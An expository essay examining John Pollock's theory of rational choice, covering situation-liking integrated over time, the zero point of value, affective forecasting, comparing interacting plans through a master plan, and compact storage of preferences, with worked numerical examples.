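Feelings can also go wrong, because they depend on beliefs. In Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, an experience machine can make the world seem any way a person chooses, and once inside, she doesn't know she is in it. Pollock imagines wanting to construct a unified field theory in physics, a task beyond his ability. The machine could make him believe he had succeeded, and he would be quite content, but he thinks this is no reason to enter it.

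He concludes that an agent should try to make its situation more likable, not just to like it more. A situation's likability is therefore how much the agent would like it if it had true beliefs about everything relevant. Suppose the walker likes her hike at 10, partly because she believes that a neighbour is looking after her dog. In fact the dog has escaped, and she would like her situation at only 1 if she knew this, so its likability is 1.

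Pollock treats the walker's feeling about her situation as a defeasible reason to value it. Learning that a false or missing belief affected the feeling defeats that reason, and a fuller correction overrides a less complete one. Suppose a friend has already found the dog. If the walker would like her situation to degree 9 if she knew the whole story, its likability is 9.

This correction is in some tension with the case of the traveller, where a feeling took priority over a desire. Pollock says he would refuse the machine because he wants to really construct the theory, so here a desire seems to take priority over a feeling. He could reply that a feeling still decides the matter, the one he would have if he knew the truth. But that doesn't explain why a feeling he would never have should count for more than the contentment he would actually have. A better reply is that he has to choose while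 he still knows what the machine does, and he is evaluating a life of mistakenly believing that he has succeeded.

People may also be reluctant to enter the machine for other reasons, such as doubting that it works or not wanting to leave a familiar life. To control for this, one can ask whether someone who learned that the machine had produced her present life would want to leave the machine. If she would rather stay, attachment to the familiar may explain much of the original reluctance.

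The agent still has to estimate how it would feel if it knew the facts. According to Pollock, people evaluate a possible situation by imagining it, asking themselves how much they would like it, and introspecting the result. The walker can include the facts when she imagines a future situation. She can picture herself on the ridge while the dog runs loose, instead of picturing only what she would see from there.

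Asking how much someone would like a situation if she were fully informed works less well when knowing the facts would change the situation. A person can enjoy a surprise party only if she doesn't know about it in advance, so imagining her fully informed in the days before it removes the surprise. Past discoveries are also an imperfect guide. If the walker once learned halfway through a hike that her dog had escaped, her misery included the shock of finding out, which an undiscovered loss would not have caused. The person with the surprise party could instead ask how much she likes the prospect of being surprised. That seems sensible, but she would then be judging the situation from outside, not predicting how she would feel in it.

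### Liking as a rate

How much an agent likes its situation can change from minute to minute, and a plan may have unpleasant early steps and a reward long after its last one. Pollock therefore treats situation-liking as the rate at which value accumulates, much as speed is the rate at which a traveller covers distance. The value of a scenario, meaning one complete way things might go after the agent acts, is the total:

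value(scenario) = ∫ situation-liking(t) dt, from the time of the action to the end of the agent's life

The integral is the area under a graph of liking against time. Suppose a filling would lower the walker's liking by 8 points for an hour, while the untreated tooth would lower it by half a point for 100 hours. The filling takes 8 point-hours off the integral but prevents a loss of 50. If she stopped counting when she left the dentist, she would leave out the 50.

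Pollock runs every scenario to the end of the agent's life, because he finds no natural earlier point at which to stop, and because if scenarios differed in length, one might come out ahead merely because it took longer. The plan's expected value is the average of the scenarios' totals, weighted by their probabilities. He sees no reason to give later feelings less weight, except that the agent may not live to have them, and the probabilities already allow for that.

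For a choice about one day, the walker can ignore most of this. The figures of 10, 4 and 0 can stand for average rates over the same day, and if the rest of her life would be the same either way, comparing rates gives the same answer as comparing totals.

Kahneman and colleagues propose a similar integral for experienced utility, and likewise weight all moments equally. They base it on moment-by-moment measures of pleasure or discomfort, such as the ratings that patients in a Toronto hospital gave every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy. But they apply the theory only to outcomes for which a separate value judgement has made experienced utility a relevant standard, and they say that not all human outcomes qualify.

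Choices near the end of life show why that restriction matters. Suppose a dying woman can spend her last hour either signing papers that will secure her children's future or listening to music. Pollock's theory gives the papers some value, because beliefs about what will happen affect how much people like their present situation. If knowing that her children are secure raises her liking by 3 points for an hour, signing is worth 3. If the music would raise it by 4, then on this theory she should choose the music. If she had a month to live, she should sign, because her relief would last longer. It is hard to believe that the case for protecting her children depends on how long she will live to feel relieved.

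### What zero has to mean

Integrating over a lifetime also means that adding the same amount to every rating can change which plan ranks higher, a consequence Pollock does not draw in *Evaluative Cognition*. Suppose one plan would give an agent ten more years at a liking of 6 and another would give it fifteen more years at 3. The first plan ranks higher, with a total of 60 against 45. If the agent adds 5 to every rating, the totals become 110 and 120, and the second plan ranks higher.

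| Ratings | Ten years | Fifteen years |
|---|---|---|
| Original (6 and 3) | 60 | 45 |
| With 5 added (11 and 8) | 110 | 120 |

Adding 5 to every rating should make no difference on a cardinal scale, yet the shorter life is better on the original ratings and worse on the new ones.

Adding a constant y to every yearly rating can change which life has the higher total, because it adds y for each year lived. If a 10-year life totals 60 and a 15-year life totals 45, the new totals are 60 + 10y and 45 + 15y, and the longer life comes out ahead whenever y is greater than 3. In the original averaging rule, the constant raised every plan's score equally, but here it adds more to a longer life. When the length of life is uncertain, the constant adds y times the agent's expected remaining lifetime, so it cancels out only between plans that leave this expectation the same. Multiplying every rating by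 a positive number still doesn't change the ranking. For example, doubling the original ratings gives totals of 120 and 90.

Many everyday plans carry a small risk of death. Suppose the hike brings a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident that staying at home does not, and the walker has 40 years, or about 350,000 hours, to live. The risk shortens her expected life by 0.35 hours. Six hours of hiking at an average rating of 5 instead of 4 gain her 6 point-hours. If she would rate the rest of her life 4 on average, her expected loss from the risk is 1.4 point-hours, so she should go. If she adds 20 to every rating, the gain is still 6 but the expected loss is 8.4, so she should stay at home.

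We could avoid the problem by comparing average liking per year instead of the total. The ten-year life then has the higher average, 6 to 3, or 11 to 8 after the change. But the average gives no weight to length, so it implies that someone who can have ten more years at 6 would be worse off with an eleventh year at 5, even if she would enjoy every day of it.

If the agent uses totals, it needs a ratio scale, and zero must be the level at which extra time neither adds to nor subtracts from the value of its life. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth pictured happiness as the area between a curve of pleasure and a zero line, and the size of that area depends on where one draws the line. Pollock compares quantities of liking to mass and area, which have natural zeros, but doesn't explain how to find the zero of liking. Changes in liking have an obvious zero, which is no change. This is enough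 for comparing plans that don't change how long the agent lives, but it doesn't determine the value of an extra year.

Kahneman and colleagues think the experience of being "neither pleasant nor unpleasant" is distinctive enough to serve as a natural zero, much like the feeling of being neither hot nor cold. If someone puts one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a warmer pail, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. The temperature that feels neutral varies with the context, but they hold that the neutral feeling is constant.

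A recognisable neutral feeling is useful, but the agent also needs a reason to think that a year at that level adds nothing. Brown points out in *Better than nothing* that defining a zero isn't enough to produce a ratio scale, because the zero may be as arbitrary as the Celsius scale's. Equal spacing doesn't provide a zero, and the Happier Lives Institute, which studies well-being surveys, treats linearity and neutrality as separate challenges.

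The walker could look for her own break-even level by asking which hours she would rather sleep through, if nothing else would change. She would probably skip an hour in the dentist's chair and keep an hour on the ridge. Between them is an hour she would be equally happy to live through or miss. That hour gives zero a meaning, but she finds it through her preferences rather than by examining how she feels, and it may not be an hour that feels neutral. If she values being alive and aware, for example, she might prefer an hour that feels neither good nor bad to an hour of dreamless sleep.

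### Predicting one's own feelings

Even with a suitable scale, an agent choosing a plan has to predict how much it will like each outcome. Psychologists call such predictions affective forecasts. In a typical study, they ask people how they would feel after some event, such as the end of a relationship, and compare the answers with how people who have been through it rate their feelings. People often expect the event to affect them more strongly, and for longer, than it seems to.

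Part of the gap may come from differences between the questions. Someone who imagines a break-up is likely to report how she would feel about the break-up. If researchers later ask how she feels in general, her answer also reflects her work, her friends and the weather. The two answers could differ even if both are accurate. Matching the questions removes this problem, but it also changes what the study measures. The general question is the relevant one for Pollock's integral, because situation-liking is an overall feeling. If a person correctly foresees how sad a break-up will make her, but forgets that she will spend most of the day thinking about other things, she still overestimates its effect on her life.

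Some forecasting errors don't change which plan is best. Suppose the walker predicts 10 for a dry hike, 4 for a day at home and 0 for a wet hike, but exaggerates every difference from a day at home by a factor of two. Her true likings would be 7, 4 and 2. The hike is then worth 4.5 instead of 5, and she is still right to go, because exaggerating every difference by the same factor doesn't change which plan ranks higher. But if she overestimates only the dry hike, the true figures are 7, 4 and 0. The hike is then worth 3.5, and she should stay at home.

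Misjudging how long a feeling lasts can distort a choice in the same way. Suppose a person expects a new car to raise her liking by 2 points for ten years, a total of 20, and a shorter commute to raise it by 1 point for ten years, a total of 10. If the pleasure of the car fades after one year while the benefit of the commute lasts, the true totals are 2 and 10. She could predict her feelings in the first month perfectly and still choose the car, which is the worse plan. Pleasure can fade much faster. Kahneman and colleagues note that the pleasure of eating a food normally falls to zero, or turns negative, when a person keeps eating after she is full.

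A forecast may also rely on what people think they like instead of what they like in practice. *Experiences of liking versus ideas about liking* (Ledgerwood, Eastwick and Gawronski, 2020) distinguishes how much people like things when they encounter them from what they believe they like. Research on attraction suggests that people's general ideas about what they like mainly predict choices made at a distance, such as whether to join a dating site that advertises highly intelligent members, and are less useful for predicting how people respond to situations they have experienced directly. An agent usually chooses a plan at a similar distance, so it is likely to rely on general ideas about liking when it needs to predict how much an outcome will be liked once experienced.

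Pollock's traveller made this mistake for years. She could have corrected it with something like the induction Millgram describes, in which a person learns from her own pleasure what is worth pursuing. If she had enjoyed only one of her last ten trips, that would be better evidence about the next one than her belief that she loves to travel. She would do best to record how she feels during each trip, because people tend to judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its end.

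## Comparing plans that differ in scope or affect one another

Once the walker has a probability and a likability for each branch of her tree, she can calculate the expected likability of any plan she has thought of. The rule's last step is to adopt the plan with the highest expected likability. Pollock (2005) rejects this step in *Plans And Decisions*, arguing that no definition of a best plan would make finding it the aim of rational choice. One difficulty is that some plans cover more than others, and another is that a plan's value depends on what else the agent intends to do.

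### Plans of different scope

Suppose the walker compares two plans. One is to hike on Saturday, which is worth 5. The other is to stay at home on Saturday, worth 4, and have her sister to lunch on Sunday, worth 3. The second plan scores higher, at 7, but only because it includes Sunday. She could hike on Saturday and still have her sister to lunch on Sunday, which would be worth 8.

Pollock illustrates this with an office robot that has to deliver a document to either of two offices. If the plan for the first office scores higher, adding an unrelated task, such as recharging the battery, to the plan for the second can make the second score higher. Adding the same task to the first plan puts it ahead again, and there is almost always another task to add. An agent that could adopt a plan only when no rival scored higher could therefore hardly ever adopt one.

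We might try to prevent this by forbidding plans that combine unrelated tasks. Pollock replies with the case of a driver who has to move a ton of gold and a ton of lead. Both fit in the truck, but carrying them together may damage the springs. Suppose delivering the gold is worth 10 and delivering the lead is worth 6, each trip subtracts 1 from the total, and the expected damage from the heavy load subtracts 3.

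| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deliver the gold only | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Deliver the lead only | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Deliver both on one trip | 16 − 1 − 3 = 12 |
| Deliver each on its own trip | 16 − 2 = 14 |

The driver should make two trips, but that plan combines two separate deliveries. If she isn't allowed to combine them, she will overload the truck. She can't consider every combination either, because 300 small plans can be combined in 2³⁰⁰ ways.

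It is easier for the walker to compare plans for the whole weekend. Hiking plus the lunch then scores 8, and staying at home plus the lunch scores 7. This works well if the weekend has little effect on the rest of her life. But if the hike would leave her too tired to work on Monday, she needs to consider Monday too, and the best plan for the longer period may not include the best plan for the weekend.

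A planner also needs to know which plans compete. Pollock says two plans compete weakly if carrying out both has a lower expected value than carrying out one of them alone. His example is choosing something borrowed and something blue for a wedding, where a second borrowed or blue thing would be unwelcome. A borrowed blue scarf competes with a borrowed necklace and also with a blue ribbon, but the necklace and the ribbon don't compete with each other. So the planner can't just list the scarf's competitors and choose one item.

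### The visit and the errand

Pollock describes an agent who plans to visit a friend this afternoon when an errand comes up. She has time for both, but the visit would then be too rushed to enjoy. He gives no numbers, so suppose the visit alone is worth 8, the errand alone 10, both together 9, and neither 0. These figures allow for the chance that she fails to carry out a plan.

The errand adds 10 to an empty afternoon but only 1 to an afternoon that already includes the visit. In Pollock's simpler example, a dish of vanilla ice cream is worth much less to someone who has to eat a dill pickle first.

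If the agent picks the single plan with the highest score, she will choose the errand, which scores 10, over the visit, which scores 8. This is correct here because she doesn't have time for both. If she did, the scores would be the same, but she would lose the visit's value of 8 by choosing only the errand. She has to evaluate the plans together to find out whether they conflict.

Suppose instead that she asks whether adding each new plan would improve her afternoon. The errand raises the total from 8 to 9, so she adds it, which makes the afternoon rushed. If she then reconsiders the visit, dropping it raises the total from 9 to 10. With these numbers, she can reach the best result by changing one plan at a time, as long as she reconsiders her earlier plan.

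If doing both would rush the visit so much that the two together were worth only 7, she could no longer get there this way. The table shows how much each change would add to her present plan, the visit alone.

| Change | If both are worth 9 | If both are worth 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Add the errand | +1 | −1 |
| Drop the visit | −8 | −8 |
| Add the errand and drop the visit | +2 | +2 |

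In the last column, either change alone makes things worse, but making both improves on the visit. The same is true for the driver if she has already decided to carry the gold and lead together. Replacing that plan with the gold trip alone lowers her total from 12 to 9, and replacing it with the lead trip alone lowers it to 5. She gains only by replacing it with both trips.

Pollock therefore evaluates changes to the agent's whole set of plans. A change may add several plans and withdraw several others, and its differential expected value is

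DEV(change) = EV(all plans after the change) − EV(all plans as they stand)

EV is again expected value, and leaving everything as it is has a differential expected value of 0 by definition.

### Why differences are enough

An agent doesn't need to know how good its life will be to choose between changes to its plans. Suppose the walker's health, friends and work will contribute 50 to her Saturday whatever she does. The hike then brings the total to 55 and staying at home brings it to 54, so the difference is still 1. If she wrongly put the shared part at 70, both totals would be 20 too high and the difference would not change.

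Pollock thinks people estimate differences by picking out the few features of a plan that they expect to affect how they feel. Someone considering making a sandwich imagines the effort of going to the kitchen and preparing it, then the pleasure of eating it and the relief of her hunger. If the effort has a value of −0.4, the pleasure 1 and the relief 2, making the sandwich adds 2.6. She ignores everything else that will be happening in the world at the time.

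She has to measure a plan's outcome against what would otherwise happen, which may not be how things are now. If she takes a cold remedy and feels better a week later, she can't credit the remedy with the whole improvement, because the cold would probably have gone away anyway. The part of her life that the plans share doesn't cancel out when one of them might shorten it, as with the small risk of a fatal accident on the hike.

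### Markov decision planning

Markov decision planning deals with interactions between plans by evaluating every state the world might be in. The planner specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action will lead from one state to another, and how good each state is. It then looks for the best policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state. One can define the value of a state by

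V(s) = R(s) + max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

R(s) is the immediate reward for being in state s, and the sum runs over the states s′ that might come next. The value of a state therefore includes the later rewards the agent can expect if it acts as well as possible. If the immediate reward depends on the action, as it does when the walker chooses between hiking and staying at home, the reward term goes inside the maximum.

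Suppose the walker could hike on either day of the weekend, but a hike on Saturday would leave her so tired that she would have to spend Sunday at home. On Saturday she must leave before she can see the weather, and the chance of rain is one half. On Sunday she can look out of the window first, and the chance of a dry day is 0.7. Working backwards:

- If she is rested on Sunday, she will hike if it is dry and stay at home if it is wet, so Sunday is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2.
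- If she is tired on Sunday, it is worth 4.
- Hiking on Saturday is worth 5 + 4 = 9 over the weekend.
- Staying at home on Saturday is worth 4 + 8.2 = 12.2.

She should stay at home on Saturday, even though comparing Saturday's plans alone favours the hike, 5 to 4. Pollock accepts that Markov planners largely get the logic of planning right, because they compare complete ways of acting. His main objection is that the method is impractical, because just 300 two-valued variables give about 10⁹⁰ states, and a policy has to provide an action for each.

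To compare policies, the planner must also stop counting outcomes at some point, and Pollock argues that any such point is arbitrary because later events could decide the comparison. This problem seems less serious if there is a limit to how good or bad a year can be. For an agent with a 5% chance of dying each year, the time after the next 100 years adds only about 0.12 years to its expected life, so events in that time could decide only a near tie.

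Pollock uses a puzzle about 300 blocks on a table to illustrate how many states a planning problem can have. Each block has its own button, which costs $2 to press and makes a robot arm try to remove the block. Every block removed earns $100. Half the blocks are likely to be greasy. The arm always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only 10% of the time. The player can press a button up to 300 times and can pay $1 to look at the table between presses. Everyone Pollock asked quickly saw that the best plan is to press each button once and never look. Yet there are about 10¹⁸⁰ combinations of which blocks are greasy and which are still on the table, and he found no existing decision-theoretic planner that could solve the puzzle.

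### Planning without visiting every state

One can prove the popular answer to the puzzle correct without listing any states. The first press of a button removes its block with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so it is worth $55 − $2 = $53. If a first press fails, the block must be greasy, and another press is worth only $8. No press can be worth more than $53, so 300 presses can earn at most $15,900 on average, which is exactly what pressing every button once earns.

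The proof works because the blocks are alike and don't affect one another. A planner can exploit such structure in other problems. If 300 two-valued variables fall into 100 separate groups of three, each group has eight states, so the planner has to deal with 800 cases instead of about 10⁹⁰. But if the agent's actions in different groups use the same battery or the same afternoon, the groups aren't truly separate, and the planner has to consider them together.

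Another method is sampling, in which the planner simulates what might happen many times and averages the results instead of working through every state. If the walker simulates 10,000 hikes, each worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, her estimate will typically be within about 0.05 of the true average of 5. The error depends on how much the results vary and how many hikes she simulates, but not on how many variables describe each hike.

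Sampling is less reliable for rare disasters. If one hike in 1,000 ends in a serious accident, 1,000 simulated hikes have more than a one in three chance of including no accident. The number of possible plans also grows quickly. Choosing among ten actions at each of ten steps gives ten billion sequences, so the planner still has to decide which ones to simulate.

Pollock knew that researchers were trying to group states together, but in 2000 he bet that this would never succeed in even moderately complex environments. The number of states has since proved a poor guide to what is feasible. The board game Go has more than 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, yet in 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. It explored promising moves and used trained neural networks to estimate how good the resulting positions were, so it didn't have to visit most positions.

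A program can simulate Go exactly because the game has fixed rules. Pollock (2007), in *OSCAR*, instead considers an agent that knows very little about its world. He complains that most AI planners are designed as if they already knew everything relevant, so that someone who wanted to adopt a kitten would have to know about every kitten in the world. Later game-playing programs learned a model of the game from experience, which removes part of the difficulty. But an agent can still meet situations unlike any it has learned from, and its sampling estimates are only as accurate as its model.

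### Locally global planning

In *Some Logical Conundrums for Decision-Theoretic Contingency Planning*, Pollock contrasts planners that first map the relevant parts of the world with planners that build a plan up from local relationships. His own method, locally global planning, builds small plans from local relationships but evaluates them together. The agent combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out into a master plan. Thirty plans of ten steps each give a master plan of 300 instructions, which covers only the situations that appear in those thirty plans.

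The agent improves its master plan as follows:

1. Start with an empty master plan.
2. Choose something the agent would value and work backwards to steps it can take now, which gives a small local plan.
3. Consider adding this plan to the master plan, and presume that it would raise the total by its own expected value.
4. Look for reasons to doubt this, such as a step in one plan that makes another less probable to succeed or less enjoyable.
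5. If there is a conflict, try to repair it by reordering steps, adding a step, or dropping a plan.
6. Make the change if it raises the expected value of the master plan, then return to step 2.

With the visit and the errand, the agent would first presume that doing both is worth 18. She would then notice that the visit would be rushed and revise this to 9. Dropping the visit would give her 10. But if her friend is also free tomorrow and the visit would be just as enjoyable then, moving it would give her 18.

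Step 2 allows for goals that the agent doesn't have yet. Pollock imagines a traveller in tiger country who packs a gun before she has seen a tiger. If escaping from a tiger would be worth 1,000 and the chance of meeting one is 1%, she can treat escaping as worth 10 while she plans. She should carry the gun if it would almost certainly save her and the trouble of carrying it amounts to less than 10.

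The method depends on the presumption in step 3 usually being right. Pollock defends this presumption with the same kind of argument he uses for treating events as independent until we learn otherwise. But nearly all of an agent's plans use its time, and many use its money or energy. Suppose three plans take two hours each and the agent has a five-hour afternoon. Any two of the plans fit but all three don't, so checking them in pairs would miss the conflict. A busy agent could allow for this by subtracting an amount from each plan's expected value for every hour the plan takes, based on what else the agent could do with that hour.

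The agent also has to decide when to reconsider plans it has already adopted. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions save effort by narrowing what an agent considers later. On this view, the agent ignores options that conflict with its plans unless a quick test picks one out as worth considering. For example, someone with tickets to a musical in New York might reconsider if a favourite artist announced a concert near Washington at the same time. Cariani proposes that the agent should reconsider when a conflicting option has enough value in some respect the agent can assess with almost no effort.

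A quick test of this kind would pick out an errand with a deadline today, but it might miss one whose importance becomes clear only after some thought. Cariani accepts that the test must be imperfect. If it always predicted the result of full deliberation, the agent would not need to deliberate.

### Settling on a poor plan

An agent that makes only improvements may still end up with a poor master plan, because the changes it considers may not lead to a better one. Pollock lets the agent change several plans at once, but this solves the problem only if the agent thinks of the right combination. He suggests letting each new plan guide the search. For example, when a new errand conflicts with a planned visit, the agent considers dropping the visit and doesn't have to examine the plans for next week.

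This works less well when many plans depend on one another. Suppose a person has 20 plans worth 2 each, all of which depend on her staying in her current town. Moving to another town would add 10 but make all 20 plans useless, so moving seems to leave her 30 worse off. Once she had settled in, she could make 20 new plans worth 2 each, and she would then be 10 better off than if she had stayed. She won't discover this unless, before deciding, she works out at least roughly what she would do in the new town.

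Pollock's principle is also more permissive than it needs to be. Under it, a change is rational if and only if it raises the expected value of the master plan. When doing both is worth 9, adding the errand and keeping the visit therefore counts as rational, even if the agent has already noticed that dropping the visit would be better. It would be more sensible to make whichever change is best among those she has thought of. This is close to the rule as Hitchcock stated it, which compares only the plans under consideration, but here she compares changes to her whole set of plans.

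Pollock can reply that her decision is provisional, so she can drop the visit when she finds the better plan. But if she has already acted on the decision by then, for example by paying a deposit or boarding a train, she may not be able to recover what she has lost.

### Satisficing

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, proposed in 1955 that people with limited time and information look for an option that is good enough, which came to be known as satisficing. In Pollock's description, a satisficer sets a threshold and accepts a plan that reaches it. With a threshold of 7, she would accept the visit, worth 8, and be content with it even when the errand came up. With a threshold of 9, she would reject the visit, although it is better than an empty afternoon. Pollock's agent instead accepts the visit provisionally because it is better than nothing, then replaces it when it finds something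 better.

This makes satisficing sound more rigid than it was in Simon's account, where the threshold can rise if good options are easy to find and fall if they are not. But a satisficer still wants something different from what Pollock's agent wants. Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, describes a satisficer as someone who doesn't really care about getting as much of the good as she can, and who turns down something better because the good enough gives her what she really wants. Pollock's agent would always prefer the better plan, but may not have found it yet.

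Pollock says that planning never finishes, but thinking takes time, so his agent needs some way to decide when to stop searching and act. A threshold can do this. Suppose each new plan costs 0.2 to work out, and its value is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. If the best plan so far is worth x, the expected gain from working out one more is

(10 − x)² / 20

This is greater than 0.2 when x is below 8 and less than 0.2 when x is above 8. The agent should therefore keep looking until it has a plan worth at least 8, as a satisficer with a threshold of 8 would. But if a plan worth 10 then turns up without further searching, as the errand did, the agent should switch to it.

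## Storing likings as a ranking or as numbers

To compare changes to its master plan, an agent needs a record of how likable many possible outcomes would be. Pollock argues that no agent in a complex world could store this record as a ranking, because the ranking would be too long. A ranking would otherwise be the obvious choice, since people can often tell which of two things they prefer even when they can't put a number on either. One can also calculate a cardinal measure from a ranking if it includes gambles and meets certain conditions.

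### How long the ranking would be

Pollock again imagines a world with 300 two-valued parameters, such as whether it is raining. Each parameter gives two simple situation types, such as "raining" and "not raining", so there are 600 in total. Suppose the agent cares about only 30 of these types. Ranking those 30 isn't enough, because the agent also has preferences between combinations, such as a sunny day with a friend and a rainy day with a good lunch. Nearly every combination of the 600 types contains something the agent cares about, so leaving out the rest would shorten the ranking by only about one part in a billion.

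The agent can save far more space by ignoring features that make no difference. If the price of copper doesn't affect how much the agent likes a sunny day, then "a sunny day when copper is expensive" can share a place with "a sunny day". The ranking then needs places only for combinations of the 30 valued features.

Each of the 30 features is either in a combination or not, so there are 2³⁰ such combinations, or about 1.07 billion. Pollock instead counts 2⁶⁰, which he gives as about 8 × 10¹⁹, though 2⁶⁰ is actually about 1.2 × 10¹⁸. He may have counted both values of 30 parameters as separate features, which would give 60, but no situation can contain both values of the same parameter.

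The correction weakens this step of the argument. Pollock compares the size of the ranking with the psychologist Thomas Landauer's estimate that human memory holds about 10⁹ bits. Recording an arbitrary order of 1.07 billion items would take about 30 billion bits, which is still too many, but only by a factor of 30. Estimates of memory based on the number of connections between brain cells are far higher, and easily large enough to hold the ranking.

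But Pollock thinks people care about at least 150 simple features, and probably many more. He counts 2³⁰⁰ combinations, but the correct figure is 2¹⁵⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵. That is smaller than the number of particles in the universe, unlike 2³⁰⁰, but it is still about 10¹⁹ times the number of atoms in a human brain. His conclusion therefore still holds if the ranking has to be a list with a separate place for every combination.

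### Adding instead of listing

Pollock proposes that the agent store a number for each valued feature and add the numbers when it needs the value of a combination. An agent with 150 valued features would need 150 numbers, plus one for each exception. (He allows for about 300.) He calls this store the evaluative database. He suggests that in people it consists of feature-likings, and that each entry records how much a feature can be expected to add to situation-liking over time.

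He uses ice cream and a dill pickle to illustrate exceptions but gives no values. Suppose an agent has these four entries:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Ice cream | 4 |
| Dill pickle | 1 |
| Music | 3 |
| Dill pickle, then ice cream | 2 |

The agent would calculate as follows:

- A feature with no entry counts as 0, so ice cream in a blue bowl is worth 4.
- Separate entries add, so ice cream with music is worth 4 + 3 = 7.
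- An entry for a combination replaces the entries for its parts. A pickle followed by ice cream is therefore worth 2 instead of 5, and with music it is worth 2 + 3 = 5.

Pollock defines the value of P in a context C as what P adds to it:

V(P/C) = V(P & C) − V(C)

After a pickle, ice cream adds only 2 − 1 = 1, although it is worth 4 without one.

Sometimes two entries apply that share a feature, but neither contains the other. Suppose ice cream with chocolate sauce has an entry of 6, ice cream with nuts has an entry of 5, and the agent is offered ice cream with both. Adding the two entries gives 11, but this counts the ice cream twice, so the agent subtracts 4, the value of the ice cream alone, and gets 7. Of the remaining 3, the sauce contributes 2 and the nuts 1.

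With more entries, it is possible to subtract too much. Suppose ice cream with a cherry has an entry of 4.5, and the agent is offered all three toppings. The three entries total 15.5. Each of the three pairs of entries shares the ice cream, so subtracting every overlap removes 12. That takes out the ice cream as many times as the entries included it, so the agent has to add it back once, giving 15.5 − 12 + 4 = 7.5. In general:

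V(S) = Σ V(Sᵢ) − Σ V(Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ) + Σ V(Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ ∩ Sₖ) − …

Here S is the whole description, and S₁, S₂ and so on are the entries that apply to it, except those contained in a larger applicable entry. Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ is what Sᵢ and Sⱼ have in common. Each pair or triple appears once in its sum.

The calculation gives a default answer, which may be wrong. If the agent is offered ice cream with sauce after a pickle, it adds 2 and 6, subtracts 4 for the shared ice cream, and gets 4. This assumes the sauce is still worth 2 after a pickle. If the pickle spoils the sauce too, the agent needs another entry for that combination.

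A missing entry is also ambiguous. Pollock notes that the agent may have left out a combination because it can calculate the value, or because it doesn't know the value. He thinks it is reasonable to use the calculated value in both cases until the agent learns otherwise. This is risky for unfamiliar things. A walker who finds a strange berry has no entry for it, so she would value it at 0, the same as a blue bowl. She would do better to start from what she knows about eating strange berries in general.

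### Why likings might add

The database is compact only if most combinations have values close to the sum of the values of their parts. Pollock defends this assumption by appealing to how people reason about causes. We presume that something that has an effect in one situation will have the same effect when other things are present, unless we know of interference. Ice cream causes pleasure by one process and music by another. If both processes run their course, the agent gets both amounts of pleasure. The pickle is an exception because it interferes with the process by which ice cream normally causes pleasure.

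Two things can also produce the same benefit. Suppose a cold walker would gain 3 from sitting by a fire and 3 from a hot drink, because each would warm her up. Once the fire has warmed her, the drink may add almost nothing. Pollock's theory allows for this in principle, because he attaches value to causal processes and subtracts the value of any process that two causes share. But "sitting by a fire" and "having a hot drink" have no feature in common, so the database calculation subtracts nothing and gives 6. The agent needs a separate entry for the two together.

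Exceptions like this don't make the database impractical to store. There are 11,175 pairs among 150 features and 551,300 groups of three, so the agent could give each its own entry and still have far fewer than 10⁴⁵ entries. Learning the values would be harder, because trying every pair would take more than 30 years at one new pair a day. The agent therefore has to rely on adding for most combinations it has never met, however much memory it has.

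The causal argument also assumes that liking comes in amounts that one can add. Pollock calls this "a big assumption" and defends it separately. If there is a cardinal measure of liking, his argument gives some reason to expect values to add, but it doesn't show that such a measure exists.

### Rankings that are not lists

A ranking can be stored as a rule instead of a list. For example, economists often assume that a person prefers one bundle of goods to another if it contains more of at least one good and no less of any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* explains that such assumptions let one infer preferences over many alternatives from a few observations. Pollock argues that continuous parameters such as position would make a ranking infinite, whereas an agent that stored its likings as numbers could use a formula. But the rule "the nearer the ice cream, the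 better" also ranks infinitely many positions, and it takes up no more room than a formula.

An agent also doesn't need a complete ranking. According to the encyclopedia, someone choosing among five objects doesn't have to rank the other four once she knows which she likes best. In its account, people also can't deliberate about complete possible worlds, so they restrict themselves to objects of manageable size.

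Computer scientists have designed compact ways to store preferences without numbers. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) describes one, the conditional preference network. For each feature of an outcome, the user names the other features that affect which value of it she prefers. She then states her preference for each combination of values those other features might take. Each preference holds "all else being equal", so it compares only outcomes that differ in that feature alone.

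In one of their examples, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup whatever the wine. She prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. These three preferences are enough to rank all four dinners:

1. fish soup with white wine
2. fish soup with red wine
3. vegetable soup with red wine
4. vegetable soup with white wine

The second dinner beats the third because they differ only in the soup. A network can handle the pickle in the same way. The agent always prefers having ice cream to not having it, and prefers having a pickle only if there will be no ice cream. From best to worst, this gives ice cream alone, both, pickle alone, and neither, the same order as the values 4, 2, 1 and 0 in the database.

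Such networks can be very small. If the preferred value of each of 150 two-valued features depended on three other features, the agent would need eight preferences for each feature, or 1,200 in all. If no feature depends on itself through a chain of others, the agent can also find the best outcome quickly. It first chooses the best values for the features that depend on no others, then sets each remaining feature once the features it depends on are set.

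But a network often can't rank two outcomes when each is better in a different way. Suppose an agent prefers ice cream to no ice cream and music to silence, and neither preference depends on the other. The network ranks having both first and having neither last, but it doesn't rank ice cream in silence against music without ice cream. As Boutilier and colleagues point out, separate preferences like these don't imply how the agent would trade one off against the other. If the agent stores a number for each outcome instead, it can rank the two by comparing their numbers, such as 4 and 3.

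This limitation becomes more serious as the number of features grows. If all the features are two-valued and independent, the network can compare two outcomes only when one has every good feature of the other and at least one more. This is true of about 11% of pairs of outcomes with ten features, and about one pair in 2,800 with 30. When features depend on one another, comparing two outcomes may require searching for a series of single improvements that leads from one to the other. *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2013) gives search methods that work well when the network has a simple shape, such as a chain or a tree.

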